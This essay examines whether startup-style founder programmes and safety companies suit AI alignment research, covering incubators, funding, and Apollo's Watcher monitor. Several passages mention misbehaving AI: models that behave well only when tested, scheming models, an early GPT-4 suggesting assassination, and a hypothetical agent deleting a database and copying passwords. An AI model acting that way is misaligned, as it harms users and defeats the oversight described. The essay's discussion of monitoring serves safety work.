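# Do startup-style founder models suit AI alignment research?

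## Founder programmes, alignment research and what a market test does

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. In experimental work, for example, researchers train a model to misbehave and check whether a given method catches it, or look inside a model for the patterns that produce its answers. Researchers in a branch called AI control assume that a model may act against its overseers, and design monitoring and restrictions that would prevent serious damage if it did. Others do conceptual work, such as asking why a method that succeeds on present models might fail on stronger ones. The large AI developers employ many of these researchers. Others work at universities, government institutes and non-profits. The non-profits rely mostly on grants. According to AISafety.com's list *Funding*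 (March 2026), the largest funder of work on threats to humanity's survival is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

Since 2022 several programmes have tried to enlarge this field with the founder model, which investors developed for technology companies. Funders using this model select people, help them start an organisation early and expect a few large successes to make up for many failures. An incubator helps people find an idea, a cofounder and first funding. An accelerator gives similar help to organisations that already exist. The best-known accelerator is Y Combinator in California, and advocates of founder programmes for AI safety often have it in mind. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd (2025) cited Y Combinator's record to answer the objection that great founders need no help.

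### One startup, from seed money to closure

The following company is invented, but its history is ordinary. Two engineers believe restaurants throw away too much food, so they write software that predicts how much of each ingredient a kitchen will need to order. An accelerator gives them $100,000 of seed money and three months of advice in return for 5% of the company. Forty restaurants try the software for free. When the trial ends, the founders ask for $200 a month, and three of them pay.

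The founders call the other thirty-seven. Most owners liked the forecasts well enough but never acted on them, because their cooks order by habit. Several mention another problem, which is that suppliers overcharge them and nobody has time to check the deliveries against the invoices. The founders already have the delivery records, so they drop the forecasts and build an invoice checker. Investors call this kind of product change a pivot. Eight months later, 150 restaurants each pay $200 a month, bringing in $30,000 a month, and the number of restaurants is still growing. A venture fund invests $2 million.

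The invoice checker could easily have had just three customers too. Their $600 a month would not have covered one salary, and no fund would have invested. The company would have closed when the seed money ran out, and the engineers would have taken other jobs.

A market test is the check that paying customers and investors place on a venture. In this story it does three separate jobs.

A market test shows founders when to change direction. These founders had the wrong product, and they found out within months from people who were deciding whether to spend their own money. An owner who praises the forecasts but declines to pay gives them better information than any adviser could.

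Investors also use the market test to decide who gets more money. The venture fund did not need to know anything about kitchens. It could look at how many restaurants were paying and how fast that number was rising, and compare the company with others in unrelated trades.

A market test also ends failing ventures. In the unlucky version, sales stayed low, the cash ran out, and two capable founders became free to do something else without a panel having to rule that they were mistaken.

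The accelerator depends on all three. Suppose it invests $100,000 in each of twenty companies on the same terms, and nineteen of them close. If the twentieth sells for $100 million, after later investment has diluted the accelerator's stake from 5% to 3%, the accelerator gets back $3 million on the $2 million it invested. The portfolio argument is that many risky bets are worth making because a few large successes outweigh the failures. The accelerator can be wrong about nineteen companies in twenty, provided that somebody else finds out which ones fairly soon and each failure costs only about $100,000.

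Customers are not good judges of everything. People buy useless things, and investors sometimes fund a company through years without revenue because they expect its price to rise. But a restaurant owner knows whether the invoice checker has caught an overcharge.

### What alignment research lacks

Suppose the invention is a working method for training AI models not to deceive their overseers, rather than an invoice checker. If its inventors publish it, every developer in the world can use it, including those who didn't pay for the research, and one developer's use leaves no less for the others. Economists call this a public good. The inventors could keep the method secret and license it, but then fewer systems would have it, which defeats the purpose. So an enormously valuable result may earn its inventors nothing, and an investor who looks only at revenue has no reason to fund it.

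The people who benefit from alignment research are also not the ones who buy it. If advanced AI systems cause no catastrophe, nearly everyone gains, including people who never use one and people not yet born, but they won't be charged for that benefit. AI developers do buy some safety work. They pay for things that make a product reliable, keep intruders away from their models or satisfy a regulator. This demand only partly overlaps with alignment research, so a group that follows its customers will end up working on the parts that developers happen to buy.

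The timing of the evidence is an even harder problem. A restaurant owner sees the invoice checker's mistakes within a month. A training method against deception might pass every experiment on present models, then fail on a later model that is better at recognising experiments and behaves well only during them. The decisive test may require a system that nobody has built yet, and once it exists, failure could do far more harm than losing a customer. Experiments on present models are still useful because they can refute a method. One that cannot stop today's models from lying is hardly ready for stronger ones. But these experiments cannot confirm that a method will keep working, so a subtly wrong one can produce good results for years.

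Alignment researchers mostly rely on each other for the feedback that startups get from customers. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which set out the thinking behind the field's first incubator, named asking other researchers as the main source of feedback. Even established researchers got little feedback on the Alignment Forum, an online venue for this research, and newcomers usually knew nobody to ask. That description dates from 2022 and concerns conceptual work. Kidd, whose organisation MATS trains new researchers, has since seen a shift there from theoretical towards empirical mentors and agendas. An experiment gives a researcher firmer feedback than a colleague's opinion, but somebody still has to judge whether it bears on the real problem. Many in the field call it preparadigmatic, meaning that researchers do not yet agree on its basic questions, methods or standards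 of success, so two competent judges may well disagree.

Donors face the same difficulty indirectly. Oliver Habryka of the online forum LessWrong described it to Austin Chen, who was then planning a new incubator. A rich person who wants to give money away has to trust somebody else to choose among projects that are hard to evaluate, and the available measures are much less legible than market feedback.

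### Safety companies and non-profit research groups

These programmes produce both safety companies and non-profit research groups, and people often discuss the two as if they were the same. A safety company is a for-profit organisation whose stated purpose is to make AI safer. It has shareholders and eventually needs customers. Conjecture is an example. Its founders announced it in 2022 as a startup that would scale up alignment research, with venture money from Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and others. A non-profit research group may go through the same incubator, with the same talk of founders, pitches and seed funding, but it has no shareholders and nothing to sell.

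The London incubator Catalyze Impact introduced eleven organisations at the end of its first programme. Three were for-profits, and at least seven were non-profits or expected to become so. One of the for-profits, TamperSec, was developing a secure box for AI hardware that detects physical tampering on the scale of nanometres and then deletes a secret key. It wanted up to $1.5 million to expand its engineering. Anchor Research, which expected to be a non-profit, wanted between $50,000 and $200,000 to study whether AI agents drift away from their goals when they run for days or weeks. The owner of a data centre might buy TamperSec's box, and can test it first by hiring people to attack it. It is much less clear who would buy a finding about drift, which anyone could read once Anchor Research had published it.

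A market test still does two of its three jobs for a safety company. Investors and customers decide whether the company gets more money, and it closes when the money runs out. But the test no longer provides the steering that matters for alignment. Customers steer the company towards things they will pay for, and a purchase shows that the product is useful to the buyer, not that the research behind it would hold for more capable systems. The founders of Seldon Labs, an accelerator that takes only companies, say one of the most likely ways their programme could fail is that some of its companies may drift away from the problems that matter most for safety.

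A non-profit research group has no customers whose refusal to buy would show the founders that they have the wrong idea. Its next round of money depends on the judgement of a donor or someone the donor trusts. For example, Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* offers new non-profit teams roughly $50,000 to $300,000, and its members either choose among three to six proposals in a round or leave the choice to independent experts in AI safety. Whether a group closes also depends on its funder's judgement, so a group with weak results can continue for as long as a funder believes in it, and one with good results can close because its funder has lost interest.

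Some safety companies register as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Seldon Labs helped companies in its first batch re-incorporate as PBCs. PBC status gives directors room to turn down profitable work that conflicts with the purpose, but it does not help even those who sincerely want to make AI safer find out which research does so.

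Some organisations fall between the two kinds. One PBC in the Catalyze cohort, which was building tools to automate alignment research, was willing to take donations as well as investments. Surplus, the incubator that Chen went on to launch, encourages founders to form companies, partly because charities that have recently received a lot of money can buy services from them. Such a company has customers, but they are spending donors' money. Their purchases can show that a tool helps a research group do its work, but the group's donors still have to judge whether that work is any good.

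The programmes also differ over whether to encourage non-profits or companies. Most residents at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, are non-profits, which its staff attribute to the nature of AI safety work. BlueDot, a training organisation, lets founders in its short *Incubator Week* programme choose either form, but it considers a non-profit the best fit in many cases and thinks the incentives of a growing business rarely align with doing good. Surplus, by contrast, expects tighter feedback from companies.

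### The programmes from 2022 to 2026

A programme that takes equity in a company gains if the company's value rises, while one that makes grants gets nothing back. The list gives the main programmes by starting year. Training programmes have started to support founders too. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its ten-week fellowship scheduled for 28 September to 4 December 2026.

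- 2022: Refine. Conjecture gave aspiring independent researchers three months in London to develop their own ideas about alignment, with travel, housing and about $3,000 a month. It backed individuals, so there was no company in which to take equity. It ended after one cohort of five, and Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) ruled out another for the foreseeable future.
- 2023: Halcyon Futures. Mike McCormick, a former venture investor, founded it as a non-profit and venture firm, according to the profile in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*. It makes grants, advises accomplished people on moving into the field and incubates new organisations. The grants take no equity and the venture investments do. Applications were open on a rolling basis in March 2026, according to *Funding*.
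- 2024: Catalyze Impact. This non-profit's first programme, in the winter of 2024/25, matched cofounders online and then brought the pairs to London for a month. Catalyze Impact offered mentors, a stipend on request and introductions to donors and investors, and its call for applications mentioned no equity stake. In autumn 2025 Catalyze Impact planned several programmes a year from 2026, but *Funding* showed it closed to applications in March.
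- 2025: Seldon Lab. This is the accelerator of Seldon Labs in San Francisco, for companies in AI security and assurance (checking that systems behave as promised). It invests in them at the start and so takes equity. The second batch, of six teams, had its closing presentation to investors scheduled for 16 April 2026, according to Seldon Labs' *Seldon Lab Finale*.
- 2025: Constellation Incubator. Constellation offered four months of workspace and introductions in Berkeley, even to people who had no idea yet. A Founders Residency has taken its place. It gives three to six teams that have already settled on a plan six months in the building, without funding, and Constellation never takes equity. Applications have closed for the cohort that starts in January 2027.
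- 2025: BlueDot's Incubator Week. The first, in autumn 2025, put seven people in an office for five days, and BlueDot found that matching strangers as cofounders was very hard. Applicants now normally come in pairs, to San Francisco, and can win up to $200,000. The money is a grant, without equity. BlueDot has yet to announce a date for the next round.
- 2026: Surplus. Chen's incubator for software startups offers twelve weeks in San Francisco and invests $100,000 in each. It takes equity through a SAFE, a contract that turns the money into shares at a later funding round, and Surplus caps the company's value for that purpose at $2 million, so the $100,000 buys at least 5% before the new investors' shares dilute it. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* reported in July 2026 that Chen had raised $1.5 million for the first batch. That batch was to have ten founders and to finish on 16 October, according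 to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 438*.

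## The case for creating more founders

Supporters of founder programmes argue that alignment research has too few people who start organisations, and that outsiders can increase the supply. Kidd made the fullest case for this in *AI safety undervalues founders*, published by mid-November 2025. Kidd is a former quantum physicist and, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, now co-executive director of MATS. Kidd opens the essay by declaring a conflict of interest as both a founder and a field-builder (someone who recruits, trains or houses researchers). If funders took the essay's advice, organisations like MATS would gain money and standing. Kidd also admits that many of the essay's claims have less support than they should.

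Kidd claims that a founder makes it possible for many other people to do useful work, and that the field gives potential founders too little reason to come forward. This argument doesn't depend on there being a market for the research.

### Jobs that would not otherwise exist

Kidd writes that founders have "multiplier effects" on recruiting and training. A commenter on the essay argued more precisely that someone hired by an existing organisation adds only the difference between their work and the next-best candidate's, whereas without a founder, the organisation and all its jobs might not exist.

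If one researcher in a hypothetical group of twelve had turned the job down, the group would have hired the runner-up and lost a little quality, but if the founder had stayed in a previous job, the group would not exist.

The founder can't take credit for all twelve researchers, though. If nine of them would have found other alignment jobs, the founder has added three people to the field, plus whatever the group does better than its members would have done elsewhere. The donors would also have given their money to something else. So the argument is strongest when many capable people can't find a place in the field, and when the new group does something nobody else is doing.

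Another commenter doubted that founder programmes would produce groups of that second kind. The commenter argued that founders who circulate pitches and ask advisers for feedback will hear what the field already believes, and will start one more company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kidd replied that only three or four AI safety organisations of decent size do such testing, which is very few given how large the models are and how constantly they change. Kidd would welcome a second organisation like any of the best existing ones.

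Multipliers can also increase capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful or useful. One commenter had helped to recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect on any participant was that one left an unrelated job to do capabilities work at OpenAI. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at the leading developers, while about 22% do safety work at for-profit companies. Whether the 22% count as a success depends on one's view of safety work inside those companies. Kidd accepted that some people would call it safety-washing, which means presenting work as safety progress when it mainly advances capabilities or reputation.

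### More applicants than places

Kidd's evidence that capable people are going unused comes from MATS, where applications are growing 2.2-fold a year for mentors and 1.8-fold for fellows, the programme's trainees. The number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold a year.

At these rates, fellows' applications would grow almost sixfold in three years, and the number of working researchers would roughly double. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At 1.25-fold growth a year, it would become six times larger. It would have to grow 1.33-fold a year to reach the lower target and 1.78-fold to reach the higher one, which is about the rate at which fellows' applications are already rising. On these figures, there are enough applicants even for the higher target, and Kidd concludes that the main constraints are shortages of founders and training programmes.

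Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports even faster growth for MATS, with applications rising roughly twentyfold in three years, or about 2.7-fold a year, and an admission rate nearly as low as Harvard's. But applications are a poor measure of ability, because one person can apply to five programmes and a field in the news attracts people who are merely curious. A large number of applicants also doesn't show what the field lacks, which could be money, managers or research leads (people able to set a research direction and run a team on it). The rapid growth in mentor applications is evidence against a shortage of supervisors, but only if those applicants can supervise.

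Two years before Kidd, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb the available talent. He had just started his own organisation, Apollo Research, and acknowledged the bias. He judged that Apollo's first hiring round had attracted enough good candidates to staff a handful of new groups. He guessed, without a solid method, that there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as jobs. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one counted people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He thought working alone on a grant was a poor substitute for these jobs, because few people with a family or an established career would risk it.

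Some people replied that anyone able to found an organisation could do more good as a manager in an existing one. This seems plausible at first, since a group of 100 can hire ten people by growing 10%, while a group of five has to triple in size to hire as many. Hobbhahn agreed that most people should stay where they are, but thought a few had ideas that their employers would never give them a team to pursue.

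A member of Cadenza Labs, a small research group, answered the point about management in a reply to Hobbhahn's post. This person had also believed that expanding existing organisations was better, then asked several of them why they did not hire more people. Large organisations turned out to be harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes could damage the reputation of all the others. Another commenter thought separate organisations were more dangerous, because each adds a place where hazardous information can leak or someone can accidentally do capabilities work. That commenter preferred new teams inside existing organisations, under the full authority of their leaders.

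Hobbhahn also rejected the objection that new groups might lock up talented people whom the safety teams at the large AI developers could use better. He argued that the developers can probably hire anyone they really want because they offer more money, computing power and prestige, and that when a group fails, its staff take what they have learned to their next job. This answer works for groups that visibly fail, but not for weak ones that a donor keeps funding.

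Habryka raised the same issue against Kidd more sharply, arguing that if growth is the aim, people should simply join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR Labs, which can take in a great many of them. (Habryka thinks the consequences would often be bad, and was pointing out a weakness in Kidd's reasoning.) Kidd answered that a great founder would not do more for the field there than by starting a new research organisation or training programme, but offered no estimate. Cadenza's experience gives that answer some support. Habryka's objection seriously weakens any argument based only on the number of people in the field. It is much less effective against the argument that a new group can study something the large employers neglect, or can criticise them freely.

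### Money since 2023

When Hobbhahn wrote, people in the field disagreed about whether money was short. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that the funder wanted to spend more on AI safety but lacked people to judge the proposals. She was the only person there whose main job was funding technical research, and she had no team, so a founder with a good plan could find nobody with time to read it. In Open Philanthropy's experience, seed grants to new organisations often led to complications, particularly with young founders, so it set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person to train or change careers.

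Much more money is now expected. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. Hobbhahn had proposed one-year starter packages of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for teams of up to five. At those rates, the Redwood grant would have paid for 24 to 72 new teams of five. Stan put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). Research groups get nothing from a listing until shareholders sell and then donate, so the size and timing of any donations remain uncertain.

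If even a small part of the money arrives, the case for founders becomes stronger, because donors will need somewhere to send it and existing groups can only grow so fast. The shortage Cotra described will also get worse unless donors hire many more people who can tell good proposals from bad.

### Status, pay and temperament

Kidd argues that founders are scarce despite their value because almost every reward in the field goes to research. Researchers tend to get higher pay, more respect and better access to offices and advisers. The movements that made AI safety popular grew out of universities and technical jobs, and admire lone thinkers more than people who build organisations. Kidd adds that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, rarely interviews founders unless they also do a lot of research, and that donors have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations that wanted to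 grow quickly.

Temperament adds to the problem. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, unlike most people who launch companies and charm investors. A programme that waits for founders to emerge from the existing community will therefore find few. Kidd wants the field to raise the status of founders and donors to publish calls for new organisations, with examples of what they would like to see.

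One commenter, also a field-builder, knew several very competent people who had left because the community treated everyone but researchers as support staff. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors at MATS, disagreed, and thought founders already had plenty of status once their organisation seemed promising. He worried more that encouragement would reach junior people who lack the judgement to found anything.

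About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, although Kidd had done little more than give a short talk in each programme and invite interested people to chat. Kidd takes this as a sign that founders come forward once somebody makes the option clear, but does not claim to have caused it, since most of them were probably interested already. If so, low status was probably not holding many of them back. The 10% figure also does not measure how good their organisations are.

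### Small bets on new ideas

Kidd rejects the common objection that alignment research has too few good ideas to give new organisations useful work, and lists research agendas that many more people could work on. A research agenda is a connected set of questions and methods that can occupy a team for years. The list includes AI control, as well as scalable oversight, which is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

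Kidd also argues that a shortage of ideas would be a reason to fund more founders. If nobody knows where the next good idea will come from, a donor should fund a portfolio of many cheap attempts. Contests, prizes and incubators for research agendas, such as Refine, are ways to do this. Most clever people have never worked on alignment, so some of them may have good ideas that the present field would never have.

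The argument depends on the same conditions here as in venture investing. If thirty small teams each have a one in thirty chance of finding a valuable agenda, and the teams are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will find one. But if all thirty ask the same few advisers what to work on, they may all make the same mistake. Somebody also has to recognise the good agenda when it appears, and the failures must do little harm. A commenter on Kidd's essay argued that an investor can lose no more than the money invested, but a bad alignment organisation can make the world worse, so high variance is not automatically attractive. Kidd thinks serious harm is hard to cause unless someone starts another frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group, given how much effort across the whole economy already goes into making AI more capable.

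### Fast growth and the quality of the field

An influential 2022 memo warned that a mass movement for AI safety would dilute the field. Kidd admitted to not really understanding this worry. Donors and advanced training programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply, and forums can moderate weak posts. If these measures fail, donors can slow growth by giving less money. The average researcher might even improve, because most talented people are still outside the field. Even if the average fell, Kidd would expect the larger field to achieve more in total.

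The replies explain the worry better than Kidd did. One commenter compared it to "Eternal September", early internet users' name for the period after 1993, when newcomers joined discussion groups faster than the old members could teach them the customs. Research fields also depend on people passing on what they know. The table shows how many people in a field would be recent arrivals at different growth rates if nobody left.

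| Growth | Rate per year | Share who joined in the past two years |
|---|---|---|
| Kidd's estimate for working researchers | 1.25-fold | 36% |
| Kidd's lower target, tenfold in eight years | 1.33-fold | 44% |
| Kidd's upper target, a hundredfold in eight years | 1.78-fold | 68% |
| Hobbhahn's preferred pace, tenfold every two years | 3.16-fold | 90% |

At the present growth rate, experienced people outnumber newcomers by almost two to one, and the lower target would change this only slightly. At Hobbhahn's pace, each experienced person would have to teach nine newcomers, in a field where even experienced people disagree about the basic questions. Dilution is therefore a serious objection to the most ambitious plans, but only a weak one to somewhat faster growth.

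High standards at the later stages don't remove the problem either. The same commenter pointed out that sorting applications takes skilled people's time, and that stricter filters reject more good candidates by mistake. Newcomers also learn from one another in local groups long before they reach a programme like MATS. Habryka added that some rejected people learn to imitate whatever the selectors look for, while others press for lower standards, as has happened at elite universities. Kidd had felt little such pressure and said that the bar at MATS had risen with every programme, which Habryka flatly disputes.

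### Whether a programme can supply founders

Catalyze Impact announced plans for an incubator before Kidd's essay appeared. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program* described the small number of AI safety organisations as a bottleneck in itself. There was a gap for such an incubator because Charity Entrepreneurship, a well-known incubator for charities, had no plans to work on AI whatever funding it was offered, according to a staff member's reply to *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023).

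A commenter on Catalyze Impact's announcement liked the plan but argued that the organisations an incubator adds would not necessarily improve the world, even though a better world might well contain many more alignment organisations. The most valuable organisations are probably among the hardest to start, because their ideas are unfamiliar and difficult to explain to donors. An incubator that makes every kind of organisation a little easier to start will mostly produce more of the easy kinds. To change the mix, it would have to give the most help to people whose plans look least convincing on paper.

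Kidd disagreed with those who say that great founders need no help, citing Y Combinator and personal experience. At a workshop run by Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, in the winter of 2021/22, Kidd met people and made impressions without which it would have been hard to expand MATS. Offices such as Constellation provide similar opportunities, because donors and respected researchers spend time there. This is good evidence that introductions help capable founders raise money, though they would help a persuasive founder with a bad idea just as much.

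### Senior founders in 2026

The programmes mainly serve people whom donors don't yet know, but some recent founders are already well known. LawZero's launch announcement (2025) introduced a non-profit led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most-cited AI researcher in the world, to develop AI that is safe by design. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, has founders from cryptography and other fields who want to define safety properties precisely and then build mechanisms that guarantee them. Founders with such reputations have little use for $100,000 and introductions to donors. But they show that senior scientists will start alignment organisations with no prospect of a market.

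On 8 October 2026, Bengio tried to draw more senior people out of the large developers with *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), a letter to former students and others who built on Bengio's work. It reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's research, but that LawZero and groups like it lack time and people. The letter is mostly an appeal to join such groups. No organisation founded in response appears to have made the news by the end of November, though less than two months is a short time to leave a job and start an organisation.

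Two departures shortly before the letter didn't produce new organisations either. BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left both Anthropic and the AI industry. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, an established group that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Two cases are weak evidence, but experienced researchers who want to leave a developer may prefer a good existing group to a new one.

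The kind of founder the field needs may also be changing. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd guessed that AI would increasingly replace or assist the people who run experiments, and that mentors would start to care more about strategic knowledge again. This forecast affects the argument about unused talent because many MATS fellows train to run experiments. If AI does much of that work, a group that once needed twelve people may need three, and the number of jobs a founder creates will matter less than the founder's choice of what to study.

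## The case for safety companies that sell to customers

Kidd's argument for more founders would hold even if nobody paid for alignment research. Other supporters of startups think that customers will pay for some of it, and that founders who have to sell something will find out sooner whether their work is useful.

An early version of this view came in 2024 from AE Studio, a consultancy that was moving into alignment and hoped to start companies of its own. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* advised people who can't tell whether they are making progress on alignment as a whole to pick a smaller problem and treat their customers' opinions as feedback. AE Studio expected most of the companies to fail and a few to matter enormously.

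AE Studio put the main weakness of this advice in a footnote. Founders who follow it are grounded in "your society's perception of reality" rather than in reality itself, which makes progress harder, though AE Studio thought the trade often worthwhile. It also took seriously the worry that customers would reward ideas that work on current models but fail on stronger ones. It replied that people could probably detect such a failure, which would convince more of them than theory had, and that repeated revision might turn an idea that doesn't scale into one that does. Both replies depend on the failure coming early enough for someone to learn from it. AE Studio conceded in another footnote that this is harder if AI improves very fast.

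### Revenue and visible failure

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes make this case in *AI safety needs startups* (2026), which BlueDot published. Landes works at BlueDot, and Mawby attended the first Incubator Week and is now building a safety company. They concede that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but they think companies learn things that researchers can't.

They compare AI with card payments. A payment passes through the shop's card reader, a payment processor, a card network and a bank. The firm at each step sees different signs of fraud and can stop some of it, so it would be foolish to leave fraud prevention entirely to the banks. A request to an AI application also passes through several companies' software on its way to the model and back. A safety company that sells a filter or monitor at one of these points will see misuse that an outside researcher never hears about, and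 can act on it.

Revenue then shows whether the product is worth having. People who buy it want it, and those who don't either haven't heard of it, think it costs too much or have no use for it. Mawby and Landes contrast this with grant-funded work, where research directions, careers and whole organisations can last for years because somebody keeps persuading grantmakers and other researchers of a thesis. Research that nobody adopts fails unnoticed, whereas a company without buyers goes bankrupt, and everyone can learn from that. They even defend some drift from a company's original mission, arguing that the mission may have been a bad idea.

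The criticism of grant-funded work describes a real incentive, since a non-profit research group can continue for as long as a funder believes in it. But Mawby and Landes name no group that has survived this way, so they don't show how common the problem is. A company can also continue for as long as its investors believe in it, and it faces the discipline of earning revenue only once they insist on it. Safe Superintelligence started in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

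Bankruptcy is also weaker evidence against a safety company's method than it looks, because developers can use published research without paying for it. Mawby and Landes accept that businesses won't pay for plenty of important work, and they want non-profits to take longer-term bets alongside companies. So the argument gives founders a good reason to look for buyers, but it doesn't justify donors dropping research that businesses won't buy.

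### Hobbhahn's conditions

Hobbhahn tried to say exactly which work customers can steer. He published *The case for AGI safety products* in January 2026 as Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a PBC, so he was also defending his own company's plans. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means systems that can automate AI safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take an expert six months or longer. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and also earns a profit. He lists five requirements:

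- The product speeds up safety work directly, and speeds it up more than other AI work. Better testing tools for the alignment teams at AI developers would count.
- There is a clear hypothesis about why it would make AGI-level systems safer, and not only present ones.
- It makes the use of advanced AI agents safer, for example by monitoring or controlling them.
- Improving the product for its customers also improves the safety of the most advanced systems, instead of pulling work away from them.
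- Building it is profitable.

The requirement about customers matters most. Sales give a safety company fast and plentiful feedback if what buyers want is nearly the same as what reduces extreme risks. Hobbhahn calls products that don't meet this condition "an actively bad idea", because the company would have been better off without customers.

He thinks five fields can meet the requirements: automated testing of models, monitoring of AI agents, computer security, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model produces its answers internally). He excludes almost all theoretical work and most work on AI governance, where looking for customers would force an organisation to change what it works on. Some other research could cover its costs on a small scale but would never grow enough to interest investors.

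Hobbhahn gives two reasons why work on today's products should help with later systems, one of which he calls transfer in time. He expects the first systems that can automate AI research to be larger versions of today's transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Developers would train them on huge amounts of data and then on long tasks with rewards for success. If he is right, many of today's tools will still work or will need only moderate changes. For example, even if people can no longer read a model's reasoning, they will probably still be able to read the code it writes.

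The other is transfer in problem space. Few customers worry about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but many worry about models that leak company secrets. Hobbhahn admits that the two kinds of problem mostly don't overlap, but he sees two exceptions. Sometimes both problems need the same method, so a well-calibrated monitor built to catch leaks could be adapted to catch scheming. Sometimes a solution to the common problem already helps with the rare one, as when strict limits on file access hamper both dishonest employees and misaligned AIs.

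Hobbhahn says that his case depends on the transfer argument, and he accepts that anyone who thinks safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject his conclusion. He also says that his arguments are less clear for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He doesn't explain why, but an obvious weak point is transfer over time, which assumes that future systems will resemble present ones. An AI that can automate research may help design successors that don't. Alignment research includes the study of such systems, so customers can steer only part of it even if Hobbhahn is entirely right.

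Hobbhahn thinks people who only want profit would take up profitable safety work too late, because somebody has to create this market before customers know they need it, and because few people outside the safety field and the large developers understand the risks. Mawby and Landes make a similar point with the payments company Stripe. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but nobody made it really easy for programmers to accept payments until Stripe's founders did in 2010.

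A commenter on Hobbhahn's post argued that a safety company should first build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team, because successful founders usually change direction at least once. This is sensible advice for a startup, but it drops the requirement about customers just when the company is forming its habits and hiring its staff. Hobbhahn himself worries that companies will get "pulled sideways". For instance, an organisation that sells safety tests to AI developers may find that developers pay more for capability tests.

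He would like founders to find out which kind of work they have before they choose a legal form. A funder could pay for six months of exploration, and the money would become shares if the founders found a product or a donation if they didn't.

### Alignment windfalls

In AI alignment, an "alignment tax" is the extra money or time that a safer design requires, or the performance it loses. Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, calls the opposite an "alignment windfall", meaning an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and that also raises its profits within three to twelve months.

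One of Elicit's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the highly rated ones. The ratings are expensive, but an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without this training once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress, and no company could have sold a model that did that.

Elicit's product is another example. It divides a research question into small steps that a person can check, rather than asking one large model for an answer. The steps are modelled on how scientists review all the studies on a question. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the answers, so they want to see how the system reached them. The company therefore doesn't need separate teams to build the product and to make it trustworthy.

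This kind of windfall is part of the product itself, whereas most of the companies Hobbhahn has in mind sell separate tools for use with other companies' AI. Elicit suspects these tools matter less, because the AI company doesn't improve them every time it improves its product.

Windfalls can disappear, though. If a single large model became just as accurate and cheaper to run, checking every step would become an added expense, and competition would push Elicit to stop doing it. Elicit also thinks startups overlook many windfalls because they plan only a month or two ahead, and keep quiet about those they find. Regulation can create new windfalls by making unsafe designs more expensive.

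The definition also depends only on what a company expects. Training on human ratings quickly paid for itself, but a model that gives highly rated answers would sell whether it is honest or has just learned what people like to hear.

### Selling a monitor for coding agents

Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most obvious field for an AGI safety product, but he added in January 2026 that nobody had yet verified this in practice. Apollo now offers a monitor called Watcher for coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and install software, often for hours without supervision.

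Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* explains how the version of Watcher that blocks agents' actions in real time works. Fixed rules approve or reject the simplest actions, which make up 55% of the actions in Apollo's own traffic. A cheap language model checks the rest and passes suspicious ones, about 6% of the total, to a more capable and expensive model, which makes the final decision. In ordinary use, Watcher blocks fewer than one action in a thousand. It adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agents and 6–8% to the time they take.

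A hypothetical software company spends $100,000 a month on coding agents, one of which deleted a customer's database last spring. The head of security tries Watcher, which costs an extra $3,000 to $5,000 a month to run. Within a few weeks, it stops an agent from copying passwords to a public website. The engineers complain about the delay but leave Watcher on, and the company signs a contract.

This sale shows that the monitor catches failures the company cares about, in the agents it uses now, with few enough false alarms for busy people to tolerate. A donor reading a research paper about monitoring would learn much less about whether anyone can use the method.

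Even so, the head of security has a harder purchase to judge than the restaurant owner, who can add up the overcharges that the invoice checker finds. The head of security has to put a price on disasters that didn't happen, and may never notice a leak that the monitor missed. Apollo admits that security buyers find it hard to judge what prevention is worth, and is working on better estimates. It also gives a version of Watcher away, as it announced in *Watcher is now self-serve*, so a large number of users would not by itself show that anyone will pay, just as only three of the forty restaurants that tried the invented forecasting software for free bought it.

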